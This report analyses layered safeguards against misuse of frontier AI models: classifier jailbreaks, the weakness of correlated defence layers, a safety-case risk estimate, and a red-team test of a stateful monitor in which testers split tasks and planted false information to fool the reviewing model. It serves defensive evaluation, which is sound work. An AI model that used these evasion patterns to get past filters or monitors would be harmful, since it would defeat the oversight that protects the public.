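Anthropic divides access in a similar way. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

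Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the previous version of the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5 and again gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, also tested the model, but the finding Anthropic summarises concerns the risk from automating AI research, not misuse by users.

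At Fable's launch in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A jailbreak technique then prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model was back by 1 July with a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Testing before the launch had evidently missed or underrated the technique.

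In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A change like this makes monitoring more important. Out of every 1,000 requests that the old filter would have blocked, about 850 now reach the model. Nearly all are probably innocent, but any harmful ones will also get through, and investigators will no longer have a blocked request to find.

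Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about how well its after-the-fact detection works, including results for Claude's self-assessment on Fable 5, but those results don't measure overall recall either.

### Why layers don't simply multiply

Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attackers. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

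Now suppose that 5% of attackers are unusually good, so that each layer stops them only 30% of the time. If each layer stops the other 95% about 93% of the time, its average is still 90%. But the share getting through is

0.05 × 0.7³ + 0.95 × 0.068³ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%

That is about 17 times as many, and nearly all of them are the good attackers. A developer that tested each layer separately would measure 90% both times, so it could not tell the two cases apart.

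Adding another layer of the same kind helps much less than it seems to. If the layers failed independently, a fourth would cut the share of attacks that get past all of them from 0.1% to 0.01%. If the same 5% of attackers tend to fool every layer, a fourth would cut that share only from 1.7% to 1.2%.

The difference comes from covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If q₁ and q₂ are an attacker's chances of getting past two layers, then across all attackers

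share past both = average q₁ × average q₂ + covariance of q₁ and q₂

The covariance is positive when the same people tend to get past both layers, but it can also be negative. Suppose half of the attackers are careless and half are careful. One layer stops all of the careless attackers and 80% of the careful ones, while the other stops 80% of the careless and all of the careful. Each layer stops 90% of attackers overall, and together they stop everyone.

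The best argument for including post hoc monitoring in the stack is that an attacker who is good at disguising prompts may be no better than anyone else at hiding payment details or months of account history. If a monitor that stops 90% of every kind of attacker replaces one of the three layers in the example, the share getting through falls from 1.7% to about 0.3%.

That assumes the monitor acts in time. If half the attackers it detects have already got what they wanted, it stops only 45% of those who get past the other two layers. The share getting through is then about 1.6%, compared with 2.9% for those two layers alone, and the monitor gives little more protection than the layer it replaced.

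Developers could measure this overlap by running the same attacks against each layer with the others switched off. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks get past the model's refusals and 100 get past the filter. If the failures are independent, about ten should get past both. If 60 do, the filter stops only 40% of the attacks that the model failed to refuse, even though it stops 90% overall. OpenAI's published results for Astra don't allow this comparison, because the jailbreak figures come from the model without filters, while SecureBio tested the model and filters together on a different set of requests.

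### From test results to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes arguments that a model lacks the skill to cause serious harm from arguments that safeguards prevent people from using that skill. OpenAI can't make the first, simpler argument about Astra's hacking ability, so the case for releasing Astra has to rely on the safeguards.

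Clymer and colleagues show how a developer might turn tests of safeguards into a single estimate. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how long each red-teamer takes to get each additional answer. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

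In this exercise, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, since constant bans would interrupt their search for weaknesses. It then adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. This time is measured separately, and experts adjust it to account for illegal methods that testers can't try.

The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

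Here, *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after *t* days, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk if nobody had released it.

In an invented example, 100 people try to cause harm each year. Half give up after 30 days and half after 100.

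| | Success in 30 days | Success in 100 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 1.05 |

With safeguards, attackers spend 70% of their time getting around refusals, filters and bans. An attacker with 100 days therefore has 30 left for the project, and succeeds as often as someone who spends 30 days with an unprotected model. The safeguards reduce the uplift from 5.45 extra successes a year to 0.5.

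The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that attackers lose 70% of their time. If new accounts are easy to get, attackers might lose only 40%. Their chances of success could then rise to 1% and 6%, and the uplift could rise to about three successes a year, six times the original estimate. A developer that has never properly tested how long a ban delays people could easily be wrong by that much.

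Post hoc monitoring also affects how quickly the developer responds when a safeguard fails. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has three months to deal with a new universal jailbreak and may take a month to respond, which leaves about two months to notice it. If the jailbreak circulates privately and goes unnoticed for ten weeks, a month-long response finishes too late. Red-teamers can search public forums for new jailbreaks, but monitoring real use may be the only way to discover one that its users keep private.

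Several other inputs are difficult to measure:

- Nobody knows how many people try to cause large-scale harm, or how long they persist. Experts have to guess, although usage records could give a minimum for the number who ask a model for help.
- The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but a widely shared one could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.
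- The testers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for, and their requests must cover what those people would ask.
- The argument covers beginners with less than $30,000, whose attempts take at least two weeks. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes well-resourced groups, and Astra can produce an attack much faster than that.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and suggest choosing cautious values to compensate. But they warn that too much caution can produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The method seems most useful for showing which measurement matters most. In the invented example, that is the time an attacker loses to the safeguards. A developer can test this much more easily than it can count potential attackers.

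### Letting outsiders test the monitoring

Most red-teamers try to get a harmful answer. To test monitoring, they also have to behave like people pursuing a project, and somebody has to record whether the monitor detected them and how long it took.

In the two-month exercise described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, testers made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions on a monitor that groups related conversations. They worked on hacking tasks that GPT-5.2 could solve but their own weaker models generally couldn't, so a success showed that the stronger model had helped.

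The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task into steps within one conversation, but with so few sessions, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. It caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which testers planted false information to mislead the model that reviews suspicious groups. The monitor flagged more harmful requests as related activity built up across sessions, which is good evidence that keeping information from earlier sessions helps. More activity within a single conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens.

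Testers could see the monitor's scores and erase its memory of their earlier attempts. Real attackers can't do either, so in those respects the test was harder for the monitor than normal use. But the testers were among the paper's authors, so the exercise was less independent than an outside audit. It also tested a monitor that responds while the user waits, so it didn't show whether human investigators would have pieced the attacks together later.

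A developer could run a similar test of its whole post hoc monitoring process. Outside testers would open ordinary accounts and spend a month on harmless projects that resemble misuse, and the investigators wouldn't know which accounts were theirs. If the investigators found 24 of 40 testers after a typical delay of nine days, estimated recall would be 60%, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 74%. The developer would also learn how long detection takes, which it needs for a safety case and can't learn from ordinary jailbreak tests.

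In late 2026, some evaluators gained access that would make such tests easier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

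In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes making embedded evaluators part of US law. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

Evaluators inside a company could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust. They could compare the date misuse began with the date of the ban, or find out whether published cases resemble unpublished ones. They could also plant test accounts and see only the results, so that another organisation wouldn't get access to customers' conversations. However, METR is best known for measuring what models can do, and the other three mainly study how models behave or work internally. Misuse monitoring may get little attention unless the agreements specifically cover it.

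### When later monitoring was not enough

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

Anthropic already required customers of its strongest models to let it keep records, with some exceptions, and it was banning millions of accounts. It still chose not to continue releasing models, which suggests that it considers some harm too serious or too quick for later bans to make up for weak filters. WORLD's description could also cover systems that flag misuse after the model replies, in which case Anthropic may doubt its monitoring as well as its filters.

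Press coverage sometimes confused the release pause with a separate training delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release. But according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the six weeks apply to training the next model, and no particular incident prompted the delay. The release pause has no fixed length because it depends on better safeguards.

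The pause covers only the general release of new models. People can still use and misuse Fable 5.2, which came out three weeks earlier, and Anthropic can offer new models to vetted organisations. Those customers are easier to identify and investigate, but someone could steal their credentials.

Anthropic's motives also warrant caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that Anthropic announced the pause amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and that its shares rose on the news. The rise doesn't show that the pause was a publicity exercise, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic sacrificed much by pausing.

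OpenAI, by contrast, held Astra back for several weeks, decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and released it with monitoring as one layer of protection. Both companies treated stronger protection before release as necessary, but in practice they disagreed about when it was sufficient. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as sufficient improvement against misuse. For example, they could require a minimum score on outside tests of the filters and set a maximum time for investigators to find planted misuse.
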